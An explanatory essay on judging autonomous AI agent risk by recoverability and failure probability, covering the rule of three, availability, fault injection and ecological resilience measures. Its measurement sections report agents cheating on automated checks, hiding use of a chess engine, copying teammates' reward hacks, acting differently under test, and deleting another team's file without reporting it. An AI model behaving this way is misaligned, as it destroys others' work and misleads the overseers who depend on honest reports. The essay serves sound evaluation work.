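# Recoverability and failure probability in assessing the risk of autonomous AI agents

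## The basic terms: failure, recovery and reversibility

Recoverability is the chance that a system returns to an acceptable state after a failure, within stated limits on time, cost and remaining loss. Engineers have long used the idea for computer services and electrical equipment. It now also applies to AI agents, which change files, databases, accounts and public information with little supervision. Assessments of such agents usually start with failure probability, the chance that a harmful failure will occur during a given task, action or period of operation. An alternative proposal, rooted in computing research from the early 2000s, is to first find out how quickly and completely someone could repair the damage, and then estimate how often an agent will fail.

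### Why an agent's failure is more than a wrong answer

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, editing data or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the code that connects the tools to the model "scaffolding". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, notes that there is no consensus on the exact definition of an agent. Most definitions include some independent planning and action over several steps.

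If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a meeting, nothing happens until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can move the meeting to the wrong date itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formalizes this difference by splitting an agent's state at time t into a pair (E, W). E is the agent's context and accumulated information, which a developer can always roll back by truncating the context. W is everything the agent's actions have changed in the outside world, and only some of those changes can be rolled back. For example, deleting the conversation in which an agent sent an email resets E but leaves W unchanged, because the email has still been sent.

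An error in one step of an agent's work can also affect later steps. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure early in a supply-chain workflow causes later steps to order too much or too little stock. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for live monitoring to the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and what the agent's design enables it to do, such as chaining tools or keeping memory between sessions.

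Most agent actions seem to be repairable. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) and found that only 0.8% looked irreversible, typically emails to customers. This figure is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time, without information about the customers' wider systems. The sample also over-represents jobs with long runs of calls, such as repeated file edits, which probably lowers the percentage. Even at face value, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample, and the figure doesn't measure how serious their consequences were.

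### Where recovery sits in ordinary risk assessment

Ordinary risk assessment combines likelihood with severity. The EU's AI Act does so in its definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and IMDA does the same. For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned the idea into a score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

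A violation is a breach of a preset constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations. Each violation gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the E term is the average weight over tasks with a violation.

This formula has no separate term for repair, so repair can affect the result only through severity. IMDA accordingly lists reversibility among the factors that affect impact, along with access to sensitive data. Its example contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them, with one that emails outsiders.

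A severity weight chosen with backups in mind will be sensible, but it combines the damage done per hour, the number of hours and whatever damage remains afterwards. These quantities have different remedies, often controlled by different people, and an assessor can't tell from a single weight which remedy would help most. Dayos, an enterprise-automation company whose case IMDA published, scored every type of IT support ticket separately for severity and reversibility before an agent handled any of them.

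### A file, a payment and an email

Suppose an office agent makes three mistakes. It deletes a project file, but last night's backup has a copy. It charges a customer $900 twice. It emails a confidential price list to the wrong client, who reads it.

Someone notices at 2 p.m. that the file is missing and has it back from the backup by 3 p.m. The *recovery time* is the time from the start of the failure, at 9 a.m., to the return of an acceptable state, which is six hours. The first five of those hours are *detection latency*, the time before anyone noticed. *Restoration* means putting back the exact earlier state. It is possible only during the *undo window*, which here lasts until the backup system overwrites the copy.

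*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If a colleague edited a file at eight in the morning, before the action, a backup from the previous night would fail the first requirement because it would lack that edit.

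The company refunds the $900 on Thursday. The customer's balance is right again, but the customer went three days without the money and may have paid an overdraft fee. A refund is *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect without removing it. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the existence of a refund does not show that the consequences are bounded, and that an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. The effects that remain can also be trivial. In one of their experiments with SQLite, a small database system, dropping a table that the agent had just created left behind an empty internal bookkeeping table.

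The sender of the email can apologise or ask the client to delete it, but, as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, nobody can unread it. The harm that remains after recovery is complete is the *residual loss*, which here is nearly all of the harm.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can restore the state that existed before an action, and it depends on the setting as well as the action. A delete command, for example, is reversible only if the disk has a backup. Undoing a command also may not undo its consequences, since reverting a local file does not retract a software release built from it. For that reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo in terms of an action's consequences instead of the command.

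A failure can be reversible but hard to recover from, or the reverse. The double charge is not strictly reversible, but its recoverability is high if the company accepts "customer repaid within a week, with no more than $50 in fees" as a good enough outcome. The file deletion is reversible, but if the backup lasts seven days and people open the folder once a month, the backup will probably expire before anyone notices the loss, so recoverability is poor.

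Other technical fields define recoverability differently. Electropedia's entry *recoverability* (2015), part of the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes it as an ability to recover without corrective maintenance, and suggests measuring it as the probability of recovery within a specified time. The software standard ISO/IEC 25010, as quoted by the software-architecture site arc42, refers to recovering "the data directly affected" and re-establishing the desired state. Neither definition accounts for loss that remains after recovery, as when the client has already read the price list, so the definition used for agents needs a stated residual loss as well as a deadline.

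Electropedia's entry *restoration* (2015) is looser than exact restoration. It requires only that the system be up again, so a shop server that restarts without the morning's orders would qualify. Under Electropedia's entry *time to restoration* (2015), the interval starts at the instant of failure, or at detection if nobody can establish that instant. This exception can mislead when applied to agents, because a silent error of unknown age, found after weeks and fixed in an hour, would be logged as a one-hour recovery. Electropedia's entry *mean time to restoration* (2015) deprecates "repair" and "recovery" as readings of the R in MTTR, but much of the computing literature uses one or the other.

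Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, define recoverability differently, as a system's ability to choose a justified saved state and a permitted next action after a failure, or to hold off from continuing. By their standard, an agent that restores a draft that had failed its check has made a bad recovery decision, even if it then happens to repair the draft and ends with a good document. They judge the choice of restart point, whereas recoverability defined with a deadline is the probability that the system recovers in time.

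### Expected loss

A short identity ties the terms together:

loss per month = f × (c × T + R)

Here f is the number of failures per month, c the loss per hour while a failure lasts, T the recovery time in hours and R the residual loss per failure. The number of tasks and the failure probability determine f. An agent that performs 2,000 tasks a month and fails harmfully on 0.2% of them has f = 4.

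Take c = $100 and T = 5 hours, and compare two improvements: halving the number of failures, and halving the recovery time.

| Residual loss R per failure | Loss per month | After halving f | After halving T |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $4,500 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |

Halving f halves the monthly loss. Halving T reduces only the c × T part and leaves R unchanged, so it saves f × R / 2 less than halving f, unless R is zero. In the bottom row, doubling the speed of repair would have cut the monthly loss by 5%.

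R can reflect permanent damage that occurs only some of the time. If a backup fails to restore one time in twenty, and each failed restore costs $10,000, R averages $500 and the middle row applies. Testing the backups would lower R without changing f or T.

In the identity, c is constant and R does not depend on T, but both simplifications can fail for agents. If an agent invents an inventory figure, the cost grows with every order based on it. R depends on T when there is an undo window, because R rises from zero to the full value of the file once the backup system overwrites the last good copy. Faster detection can then be worth more than fewer failures, because it can save the file as well as reduce the time lost.

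The average loss also doesn't show how severe individual failures are. A mean loss of $20,000 a month could come from four $5,000 failures each month or one $2.4 million failure every ten years, and a small firm might survive only the first pattern. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues kept their safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and still have a high average score.

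### Availability

Computer operations has an older measure that combines failure and recovery. Steady-state availability is the fraction of time that a repairable item is up in the long run, as NASA defines it, and IEEE gives the usual formula:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean recovery time)

"Time between failures" has to mean running time here, from one recovery to the next failure.

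A system that runs for 999 hours on average before failing and then takes one hour to recover has an availability of 999/1,000, or 99.9%. A system that runs for only 9.99 hours but recovers in 36 seconds (0.01 hours) has the same availability, 9.99/10. Over a year, each is down for 8.76 hours in total, but the first fails about nine times and the second 876 times.

For a website, the fast-recovering system is probably better. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, cite research in which users perceived sites with frequent short failures as more available than sites with the same availability but longer outages. They add that a building in earthquake country has to stay standing, but letting software collapse and replacing it within milliseconds may be just as effective if nobody notices.

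The availability formula does not include R. Suppose each failure leaves $100 of irreparable damage. The slow-recovering system then costs $876 a year in residual loss and the fast-recovering one $87,600, even though their availability is identical. Candea and colleagues were writing about Internet services, where, as they note, work comes in large numbers of short tasks and a crash loses very little of it. A restart fixes most failures of that kind, but it does not recall the messages an agent sent before it crashed.

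### The strong and the weak form of the proposal

The strong form of the proposal is to replace failure probability with recoverability, mainly because recoverability is easier to measure. Downtime is roughly recovery time divided by time to failure, so cutting recovery time tenfold reduces downtime as much as increasing time to failure tenfold. Candea and colleagues argued for making recovery time the primary metric because people can check it directly. Verifying the failure rate of modern hardware components, by contrast, would take many system-years of operation. Kovrr, a company that sells risk-quantification software, applies the argument to agents. Where the evidence doesn't support even a plausible range for how often agents fail, Kovrr recommends pricing the recovery, which is observable. In terms of the identity, the assessor reports c × T + R and leaves f blank.

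The result measures how bad one failure would be, which is useful to know but is not yet a measure of risk. Candea and colleagues did not go as far as the strong form, and said explicitly that they were not advocating less effort on debugging.

The weak form of the proposal considers recoverability first and uses failure probability for the cases where recovery fails. Brown and Patterson's *Embracing Failure* (2001) is a precursor of this version. They held that hardware, software and human failures are inevitable and that designers should build for repair, but they considered this complementary to traditional fault tolerance, because redundancy and testing reduce the reliance on recovery, and recovery handles the failures they miss. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from researchers about agents that handle money. They argue that better models can lower the probability of failure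 but never eliminate it, so users need a way to limit their losses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes close to the weak form when it calls for human oversight calibrated to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since it considers reversibility alongside risk rather than in place of it.

Practitioners have sometimes taken the steps in the opposite order, reducing failures to a tolerable rate before focusing on fast recovery. Eric Brewer recalled in a comment on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap that the search company Inktomi ended up concentrating on recovery time once the time between failures was "decent".

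For the office agent, the weak form implies different responses to different mistakes. At $100 an hour and five hours per deletion, with R at zero, two file deletions a month cost $1,000 and six cost $3,000. A rough estimate of f is enough, and the money is better spent on noticing deletions sooner. With the emailed price list, T hardly matters. The company can lower R by limiting what the agent is able to send, or lower f by making the mistake rarer, but it needs a reliable estimate of f to know whether the mistake has become rarer. The strong form would work only for an agent whose every possible mistake resembled the deleted file. The weak form also covers the emailed price list, but it still requires someone to estimate failure probability for exactly those actions where a single failure may be too many.

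## How far the failure probability of an agent can be estimated

Failure probability is hardest to estimate for the actions where a single failure may be too many, because such failures have to be very rare. That difficulty is the main argument for basing assessments on recoverability. The argument has two premises:

1. Nobody can measure the rate of rare failures before an agent goes into use, because a test of practical length will probably contain none.
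2. Engineers can measure recovery as often as they like, because they can cause faults on purpose (fault injection) and watch what follows.

The argument for basing risk assessment on recovery is only partly right. An agent's failure probability can be estimated for common failures, though not for rare ones. Recovery can be tested, but the test cannot reveal which faults the agent will actually cause.

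### The rule of three

Suppose an agent performs n test tasks and none fails. If every task has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is good when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, provided they have more than 30 cases. For an agent that performs 2,000 tasks a month, it works out as follows:

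| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 2,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | under a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | six weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 125 years |

If the agent fails once in n tasks, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the last row would need 4.7 million tasks. The tasks also have to be representative of the agent's real work. Most companies can run enough tasks for the top two rows, and the first premise is wrong for failures that common.

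The rule gives an upper bound, which is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire when those bounds are used in later decisions. After 1,500 tasks without a failure, for example, the bound is 0.2%, or four failures a month for an agent that does 2,000 tasks a month. An assessor who considered every value of p equally likely before seeing these results would expect a rate of 1/1,502, or about 1.3 failures a month. Using the bound in the expected-loss formula would triple the agent's expected loss, and could lead a company to keep a manual process that fails more often than the agent.

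### What testing could not show about ultra-reliable software

Engineers of aircraft software faced the problem in the bottom row of the table decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

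They also examined two ways to avoid the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. An input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. The same may be true when a company uses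 one AI model to check another's work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the probability of another thousand is therefore only one half. Prior knowledge can improve the odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. An observer can conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the system's median life is a million hours only by more or less believing it beforehand.

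None of this sets a fixed lower limit on the failure probabilities that can be measured. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all cases. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the one-in-a-billion target takes about 1.3 years.

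Office agents are closer to this exception than flight controls are, since a company can run thousands of copies at once on simulated files and accounts. Running 1,000 copies would cut the 125 years in the table to about six weeks. But the tester then has to trust the simulated environment and whatever judges the results, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed of conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

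A checker that misses failures can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. If the checker detects only a fraction d of failures, then finding none in n tasks bounds d × p, where p is the failure probability, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(d × n). A checker that catches half of all failures therefore doubles the number of tasks needed for the same bound. The UK's AI Security Institute calls its rates of cheating by AI agents lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, presents its own cheating figures as what its current tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model.

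### What is different about agents

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. For an agent, the environment includes the wording of its instructions, its tools, its users and any other agents it works with.

The wording of a prompt alone can decide whether an agent fails a test. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its ability at chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five runs. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop, but zero uses in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high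 as 45%, so the result doesn't show that the new wording eliminated the behavior.

Other agents affect the failure probability at least as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

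These results undermine the rule of three's assumption that trials are independent. If agents work in teams of 100 and copy one another, 3,000 tasks without a failure may count as only 30 independent trials, which would raise the bound from 0.1% to 10%. The company would learn even less about the teams from 3,000 tasks completed without a failure by agents working alone.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards restores confidence. Replacing an agent's underlying model changes much more than a bug fix does. A company that switches models every three months collects only 6,000 tasks on each one, so it can't get the bound below 0.05% even if the agent never fails, unless it has good reason to carry evidence over from the old model.

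An agent may also pick up cues that it is being tested and act more carefully as a result. The test tasks then come from a different population than the real ones, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the failure probability under test more precise.

### Rates that have been measured

Some kinds of agent misbehaviour are common enough to measure well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate among 20 models was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file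 that another team was using, and did not report it.

Differences that large are useful to anyone choosing a model. Smaller ones are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. More runs narrow the interval. AISI found that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) of its cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 17%.

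However, a company can't simply multiply such a rate by its own number of tasks, because Gray Swan's figure is an average over scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. A business whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in 20% of tasks, and most other businesses would see none. To measure cheating, the scenarios also have to offer some way to cheat, which many office tasks don't.

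Cheating is also different from harmful failure. Some cheating does no damage, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice has caused harm without cheating. A cheating rate doesn't measure how bad the consequences are, either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do greater harm by cheating, even if they cheat no more often than today's.

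A company can sensibly use public failure rates as a starting point and correct them with its own records. If a model with a low public rate fails twice in its first 500 real tasks, those failures should count for more than the public rate.

### Recovery is a probability too

The second premise is that engineers can test recovery whenever they want. Recoverability is the probability of recovery given a failure, so engineers can estimate it by injecting faults instead of waiting for failures to occur.

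Testing failure and recovery separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If p is the probability that a task produces a failure and q is the probability that recovery then fails, the probability that a task ends in an unrecovered failure is p × q. If the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, p is below 1 in 1,000. If engineers inject 3,000 faults and the system recovers from every one, q is also below 1 in 1,000. Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence, which puts the product below one in a million after 6,000 trials instead of three million.

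The method can bound a one-in-a-million risk within weeks, but it requires tested values of both p and q, and it works only if the injected faults resemble real ones.

An agent's mistakes and failures of recovery may not be independent. An agent with access to the backup system could delete a file and its backup in the same mistaken clean-up. An engineer who simulates the mistake by deleting only the file will see it recovered every time. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem with redundant programs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion hours. The true figure could be once in ten million hours, and a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure.

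Tests can also overstate recovery. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. A test that counted the rejection as a successful recovery would not measure how the fault spread to other agents.

Even when the injected faults are realistic, overall recoverability depends on how often each type of failure occurs. Suppose the office agent's company recovers from 98% of deleted files but only 2% of misdirected emails. If 95% of real failures are deletions and the rest are misdirected emails, overall recoverability is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 93%. If 60% are misdirected emails and the rest are deletions, it is about 40%. Fault injection measures the two recovery rates, but the shares of each failure type are relative failure probabilities and have to be estimated another way.

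The relative probabilities of different failures are easier to estimate than absolute ones, because they require only a collection of failures and no count of the tasks that went well. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 38.1% of them as recoverable loss, 17.1% as having a real cost to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people probably post about dramatic failures more often than dull ones. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they can help evaluators choose which faults to inject.

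### Correctable decisions under ignorance

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge made a more general case for recoverability. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He concluded that people who don't know the possible outcomes of a decision, let alone their probabilities, should favour decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are cheap to correct. In the terms used for agents, these criteria are short detection latency and a low cost of recovery.

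His advice applies to adopting an agent as well as to the agent's individual actions. A company may be able to restore every file its agent changes, but it can't easily stop using the agent if the staff who used to do the work have left.

Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation (preventing predicted dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear). Wildavsky argued that where prediction is poor, anticipation uses resources on dangers that never appear and leaves less for those that do. He favoured trial and error in such cases, and accepted anticipation where people can predict dangers well.

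Both arguments are strongest for failures nobody has thought of, and weaker for those a company can list in advance and often count, such as a deleted file or a misdirected email. Judging that a decision is correctable itself involves some forecast of its mistakes.

### The reply from risk science

Calls for a "shift from risk to resilience" have come from climate and disaster policy, and risk analysts have disputed them. Aven (2019) argues in *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience* that the call makes sense only as a request to put more weight on improving resilience. He argues that resilience analysis cannot replace risk analysis, which is still needed to balance different concerns and use limited resources well.

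Aven and Thekdi (2018), in *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, set out the relationship in symbols:

Risk = (A, U) + (C, U | A)

A stands for the events that may occur, C for their consequences and U for uncertainty. The plus sign means "combined with". Resilience belongs in the second part, which covers the consequences given that an event has happened. Replacing failure probability with recoverability means keeping this part and dropping (A, U).

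They use two events to show the problem with looking only at resilience. A system copes well with the first, which has a probability of about 1%, and badly with the second, which has a probability of 0.000001%. Greatly improving its resilience to the second event would barely change the overall risk, but someone who looked only at resilience would see a large improvement and might pay for it.

Aven and Thekdi concede that adding redundancy can help even when nobody has listed the events it guards against, and that this matters most where probability estimates are unreliable. They still ask for likelihoods, but these can be broad qualitative judgements or intervals, with a statement of how strong the evidence is.

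In *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience*, Logan, Aven and colleagues (2022) object to managing risk and resilience separately, and attribute the separation to outdated ideas of what risk science covers. One practical reason to manage them together is that measures taken before and after an event affect each other. For instance, good backups reduce the harm from each failure, but may also lead staff to check an agent's work less carefully, which makes failures more frequent.

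The risk analysts have the stronger case when a company must choose between safeguards, but the company may need only a rough estimate of the likelihood of failure. Suppose that having an employee approve every outgoing email costs $900 a month and prevents every leak, and that a leaked price list costs $4,500. Approval pays for itself if it prevents more than one leak every five months, or one per 10,000 tasks if the agent does 2,000 tasks a month. Thirty thousand tasks without a leak would be enough to show that the rate is lower than that. If a leak could instead cost $10 million, approval would be worth paying for at any rate above one in about 22 million tasks. Showing that the rate is below that threshold would take some 67 million tasks without a leak, or nearly 2,800 years of the agent's work.

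## How resilience science measures recovery

A company that injects faults into an agent's environment has to decide what to record afterwards. Ecologists, earthquake engineers and disaster-recovery planners measure recovery differently, and their measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. Most of these measures need a state variable (a quantity that describes the system's condition) and an acceptable level for it. For an agent that maintains customer records, the state variable could be the number of wrong records, and the acceptable level five or fewer.

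### Return rate

The simplest measure assumes that a disturbance shrinks in proportion to its size. If x is the distance from normal, then

dx/dt = −λx

x(t) = x(0) × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the return rate, and x shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each period of length 1/λ. If λ is 2 per hour, 100 wrong records become 37 after half an hour and 14 after an hour. Two counts give a rough estimate of λ. A company that finds 100 wrong records at 2 p.m. and 37 at 2:30 can calculate λ as ln(100/37)/0.5, or about 2 per hour.

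Under this equation the errors halve every 21 minutes, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, point out that such a system can't collapse, because it returns to normal from any distance. Real systems reliably follow the equation only near their normal state. The appendix, *Return times and resilience*, adds that if stability under small disturbances implied stability under large ones, nobody would need precautions.

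The return rate λ also leaves out detection latency. If 100 wrong records go unnoticed for five hours and are then corrected at a return rate of 2 per hour, it takes another hour and a half to get down to five wrong records, and λ describes only that hour and a half.

### Disturbances that grow before they shrink

When a system has several state variables, a disturbance in one can spread to the others before it fades. In 1997, Neubert and Caswell introduced a measure of this called *reactivity*. *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics* (Verdy and Caswell, 2008) describes it as the fastest rate at which any small disturbance can initially grow. Such growth is common in predator-prey and food web models.

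Suppose an agent keeps notes in memory between tasks and uses them to update customer records. Let w be the number of wrong records and m the number of false notes, with time in days:

dw/dt = −w + 2.5m

dm/dt = 0.1w − m

Staff correct both false notes and wrong records at a rate of 1 per day. Each false note causes 2.5 wrong records a day, and each wrong record adds 0.1 false notes a day to memory. The coefficients come from an ecological example in *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman, 2015).

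If the agent starts with 100 false notes and no wrong records, the total number of errors rises to 141 after 17 hours and takes two days to get back to 100. After that it shrinks by a factor of e every two days, which is a return rate of 0.5 per day. If the agent starts with 100 wrong records and no false notes, the total falls from the start and reaches 57 after 17 hours, so a tester who corrupted only records would never see the growth.

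Both measures come from the matrix of coefficients, A, with rows (−1, 2.5) and (0.1, −1). The eigenvalues of A, which are the growth rates of the system's basic patterns of disturbance, are −0.5 and −1.5. The return rate is minus the larger eigenvalue, or 0.5 per day. Reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, which replaces the two cross-effects with their average, 1.3, so it is −1 + 1.3 = 0.3 per day. The company therefore needs to know how much each kind of error adds to the other, which takes much more data than two counts.

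The figure of 0.3 is based on measuring the size of a disturbance as √(w² + m²). If size is measured as the total number of errors instead, the case with 100 false notes starts growing at 1.5 per day. Verdy and Caswell also allow some variables to be weighted more than others. An assessor who thinks a wrong bank account number matters more than a misspelled street has to choose a weight for it, and the reactivity depends on that weight.

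Arnoldi and colleagues compared the return rate with the initial rate of recovery and with two measures of how much a system fluctuates under continual disturbance. They proved that the return rate is always at least as high as the other three scores, and found simple examples where the scores differ by orders of magnitude. A company that reports only the return rate is therefore using the most favorable of the four measures.

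### Speed of return and size of disturbance

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties of a system. *Stability* is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returns faster is more stable. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb change and still persist. Later writers often call these engineering resilience and ecological resilience, respectively.

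Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that has had six outbreaks in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature fir. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, so the outbreaks keep all three kinds of tree in the forest. Holling called this community highly unstable but enormously resilient. By contrast, the commercial fish populations of the Great Lakes were steady, but people could easily disrupt them.

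A common way to picture the difference is a ball in a valley. The ball's position is the state variable, and the bottom of the valley is the normal state. The ball returns faster on a steeper slope, but a push that carries it over the ridge leaves it in another valley, and it does not return. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, warns against taking the picture too literally. The ball has no momentum, since its speed depends only on the slope beneath it, and systems with two or more variables may have no surface that represents their behavior exactly.

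Consider two groups of agents that maintain customer records. One group shares a database. An automatic checker corrects its errors quickly, but a wrong record can lead other agents to make more errors. In the other group each agent has its own database and people check the work, so errors are slower both to spread and to be corrected. With x as the number of wrong records and time in hours, a simple model is:

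shared database: dx/dt = −2x + 0.02x²

separate databases: dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.0005x²

The first term is correction and the second is spread. The ridges are the points where the two balance, at 100 wrong records for the shared database and 1,000 for the separate databases. The table shows how long each group takes to get down to five wrong records.

| Wrong records caused by the fault | Shared database | Separate databases |
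|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 min | 1 h 24 min |
| 50 | 1 h 28 min | 4 h 42 min |
| 90 | 2 h 34 min | 5 h 58 min |
| 99 | 3 h 46 min | 6 h 10 min |
| 120 | never | 6 h 36 min |

The shared database recovers faster in every row but the last. At 120 wrong records, errors spread faster than the checker corrects them, and their number grows until someone intervenes, for instance by shutting down the agents. Fast recovery from small faults is therefore not evidence that a system will recover from large ones. A company that tested only with faults of up to 50 records would find that the shared database recovers more than three times as fast, and might choose it for that reason.

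Slow recovery in tests that start just short of the ridge is a clue that it is near. At a constant return rate of 2 per hour, 99 wrong records would fall to five in an hour and a half. The shared database takes more than twice as long because, near 100 wrong records, errors are corrected only slightly faster than they spread. Ludwig and colleagues attribute long return times to this slow movement near the ridge. Recovery from small disturbances can also slow as the ridge moves closer (critical slowing down), but Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) note in *Early warning signals* that a large shock can tip a system without this warning.

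Ludwig and colleagues illustrate a moving ridge with a raft that has a weight on top. The heavier the weight, the less the passengers need to move to tip the raft over. Adding more agents to the shared database could have the same effect. If that doubled the spread coefficient to 0.04, the ridge would drop from 100 wrong records to 50. Recovery from a ten-record fault would take 24 minutes instead of 22, a change that few companies would notice.

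### The chance of recovery within a deadline

Holling conceded that measuring resilience fully would take an immense amount of knowledge about a system. Lundström (2017), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, offers a simpler method for systems that people can simulate. The analyst picks a set of disturbances, runs the model from each one, and records whether and when the system recovers. Lundström illustrates why this matters with the April 1992 crash of a YF-22 aircraft, which researchers believe began with a sudden switch to an unsafe pattern of motion.

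One of Lundström's measures is the share of disturbances from which the system returns within a time limit. This is close to the definition of recoverability for agents, without the limits on cost and residual loss. Applied to the five faults in the table, it gives a different winner depending on the limit:

| Time limit | Shared database | Separate databases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
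| 4 hours | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 8 hours | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Meyer makes the same point about ecosystems, which can be resilient over 50 years but not over 20. The share also depends on which faults the tester includes. Without the 120-record fault, the shared database would have a perfect score at four hours.

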